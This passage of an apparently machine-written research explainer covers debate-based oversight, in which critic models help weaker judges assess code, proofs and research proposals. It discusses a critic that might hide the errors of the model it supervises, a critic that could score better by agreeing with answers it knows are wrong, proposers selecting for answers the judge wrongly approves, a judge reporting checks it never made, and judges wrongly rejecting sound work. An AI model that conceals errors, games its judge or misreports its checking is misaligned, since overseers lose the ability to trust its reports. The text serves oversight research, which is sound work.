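| gpt-oss-20B | 17% | 20% | 18% | 67% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 25% | 24% | 23% | 61% | 25% |

In the first three pairs, the critic made far fewer errors than the judge alone, and with its help the judge's error rate fell to about the critic's level. In the last two, the critic was at best barely better than the judge, so it could do little to help.

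A further test supports the first condition by showing that a critic helps less as the judge's ability approaches its own. The researchers kept the Qwen3.5-122B transcripts and replaced the 35B judge with a 122B one. Macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.805 when the proposer argued alone, but only from 0.833 to 0.837 in debate. The gain from adding the critic therefore shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. With the simpler prompt as well, the gain was 1.9 points and no longer statistically significant.

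The judge's error rate closely matched the critic's, so a program that used the critic's verdict as the label would have done about as well. The reason to keep a judge is that the critic may be untrustworthy. It is a copy of the model under supervision, so it could miss the same errors as the proposer or, worse, conceal them. A weaker judge that people trust could protect against this if it checked the critic's claims itself, but the experiment didn't include a critic that tried to deceive.

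### A judge that checks the critic's claims

Two programming problems show what checking involves. In the first, a program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes added up to s. The proposer's program reported that no such tree existed if s was less than n. This limit is too low, because the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. A star has this sum, since the root's subtree has size n and each of the other n − 1 nodes has a subtree of size 1.

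Without a critic, Qwen3.5-35B worked through the sample inputs and one trivial case, then accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the higher limit. The judge rederived the limit and tried n = 3 and s = 3, where the program continued even though the smallest possible sum is 5. It then rejected the program. The critic had reduced judging the whole program to one calculation that the judge could do.

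The second problem asked for the number of points to block on a grid. For n = 0 the right answer is 1, but the proposer's program printed 4. The critic identified this case, though it got the printed value wrong. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote in a table of checks that the program handled n = 0 separately and printed 1, but the program contained no such instruction. The judge accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

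The checking rates come from Claude Opus, which read transcripts and answered a fixed set of questions about them. Nobody has compared its ratings with a person's, and one of the judges it rated was also a Claude Opus model. Small rating errors can't explain the fall from 67% to 16% for gpt-oss-20B, but they could explain differences of a few points.

The evidence that checking matters in its own right is weaker. Both conditions held in all three successful pairs and failed in both unsuccessful ones, so the results can't show what happens when only one holds. If gpt-oss-20B had checked every claim, it might still have gained little from a critic that made more errors than it did. With only five pairs, general ability could also explain the difference in outcomes, since the three successful pairs were the most capable. The researchers' shorter account, *When does debate help a weak judge?*,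 describes the result as debate helping above a threshold of judge capability.

Instructions to check can also cause errors. In one full debate, the proposer and the critic both correctly said that a program was right. Qwen3.5-35B, which was told to verify independently, invented a bug in a line that an earlier condition had already made safe, and rejected the program.

### A critic that may agree

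Unlike an oppositional critic, this one could agree with the proposer, and the prompt for the programming problems gave it a reason to. Under that prompt, the proposer and the critic could both win if the answer was right and the critic agreed, and both could lose if the answer was wrong and the critic missed the error. The critic would also lose if it disagreed with an answer that the judge accepted.

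The critics rejected between 1% and 16% of right answers, depending on the pair, so false objections were fairly rare. They accepted wrong answers more often. The Gemini critic accepted 22% of them, Claude Opus 4.6 51% and gpt-oss-120B 53%. The study didn't include a critic that was required to disagree, so it can't show how much the scoring rule contributed to either kind of error.

The rule was only in the prompt, and nobody trained the critic on it. If it were used in training, a critic that found an error too subtle for the judge to confirm could score better by agreeing, because the judge's decision determines whether the critic loses for disagreeing. It would be safer to score the critic against known answers where they exist, as Abbasloo and Cheng did when they rewarded rulings on objections.

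### Rebuttals and pressure on the judge

The critic's opening message produced almost all the benefit. In the three successful pairs, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches on 94% to 99% of problems, and macro-F1 didn't differ measurably. With Qwen3-4B as judge, the later speeches changed 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 from acceptance to rejection, but didn't improve macro-F1.

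Stopping after the opening also uses fewer tokens. On the programming problems with the larger Qwen pair, the critic's message and the verdict used about 31,000 tokens per problem, not counting the original answer, compared with 38,000 for a proposer arguing alone and 60,000 for a full debate.

These figures describe verdicts on fixed answers. In training, the proposer adapts to the judge, and Arcadia Alignment's *debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) imitates this pressure without training a model. The researchers sampled 50 solutions to each problem from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had a weaker judge score them. They then calculated what would happen if the proposer drew n of the 50 at random, with repeats allowed, and submitted the one with the highest score. For a solution ranked r from the bottom out of N, the chance of selection is

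(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With N = 50 and n = 10, the option the judge ranks highest has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% for a single random draw. A larger n selects more strongly for options the judge ranks highly.

When the judge scored solutions to programming problems without a critic, more selection pressure raised its approval but lowered the share of selected solutions that were correct. In effect, the proposer was finding solutions that the judge wrongly approved. Showing the judge a critic's message before it scored each solution reduced this problem for programming and formal proofs. On ARC puzzles, selection already improved accuracy without a critic.

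The researchers also let the critic select the critiques that most lowered the judge's score. In the ideal version of this game, the proposer looks for the answer a that survives the most damaging critique c, where J is the judge's score:

maxₐ min꜀ J(a, c)

Selecting critiques this way did not measurably change accuracy compared with using an ordinary critique. A rebuttal from the proposer raised accuracy on programming and ARC but lowered it on formal proofs, so later speeches may matter more under this kind of pressure than they did for fixed answers.

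The main analysis covered only 28 questions, partly because each one required 52,500 calls to the debating model. The critic also had no private reasoning. It sometimes listed several faults and withdrew them before finding a real one, which could make the judge distrust it. Giving the proposer as many extra tokens as the debate used led to lower accuracy than debate on programming and ARC, but higher accuracy on formal proofs.

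### Judgements without an answer key

Researchers can check the judge on code and puzzles. Oversight is harder for research plans, long reports and other work that no program can mark. Even measuring the first condition is difficult in these cases, because a designer can't count the critic's errors without knowing which answers are right.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) instead used the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart and reported strong confidence.

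Models had to pick which of two proposals the researcher preferred. The best, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher on 60% of pairs, and nearly all the others were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Baig and colleagues estimated human agreement at 77% by sampling scores from other researchers who had rated the same proposals. The figure was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. The models' scores have a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the test separates people from most models better than it separates the models from each other.

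TASTE had no critic, but its results suggest how much one could add. If the judge and the critic are both close to guessing, the critic's verdict would help little. Even by copying Fable 5's choices, a guessing judge would reach only about 60%. Some of Fable 5's errors also look systematic. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, which implies it did worse than guessing on the other 18. On those, models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, although the instructions told them not to, and a critic with that bias would not correct a judge that shared it.

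A critic's reasons might still help where its verdict doesn't. The human discussions give some indication of this. Baig and colleagues report that discussion combined with a filter for strong confidence raised agreement with other researchers from 53% to 68%. Across all judgements, agreement fell from 53% before discussion to 49% after it. It rose only among strongly confident judgements, from 59% to 68%, and the 68% comes from just 65 comparisons. Some disagreements arose because one researcher had misread a proposal, and a colleague could point out the mistake for that researcher to confirm in the text. Others were about whether a technique would work, which the text could not settle.

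Telling a model to look harder for faults can also improve its judgement of research, though it may then reject more sound work. *SoundnessBench* (2026) asked models whether research proposals were sound and compared their answers with experts' judgements. With an ordinary prompt, Llama-3.3-70B, now an old model, identified 5.4% of the weak proposals and accepted every sound one. With an aggressive prompt, it identified 55.6% of the weak ones but accepted only 74.4% of the sound ones. The model became stricter, but it also became better at telling the two groups apart, as the gap between its rejection rates for weak and sound proposals widened from 5 points to 30. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to reward a weak proposal than to reject a sound one.

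Mathematics poses a further difficulty, even though its problems often have known answers. In pilot debates, Elasky and his coauthors found that models often reached the right number through invalid reasoning. In one case, the critic approved a solution with a correct final number but an unproved central step. Grading by the final answer would count the critic as right, although it had failed to check the argument. The researchers therefore plan to use marking schemes that score separate steps, each of which a critic could dispute and a judge could check.

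None of these studies gave a weaker judge a critique of an open-ended proposal and measured whether its decisions improved. Researchers could test this with TASTE's pairs. The judge would choose between two proposals, read a critique of each and choose again, and they would compare both choices with the experts' preferences. Critiques written for other proposals could again serve as a control.
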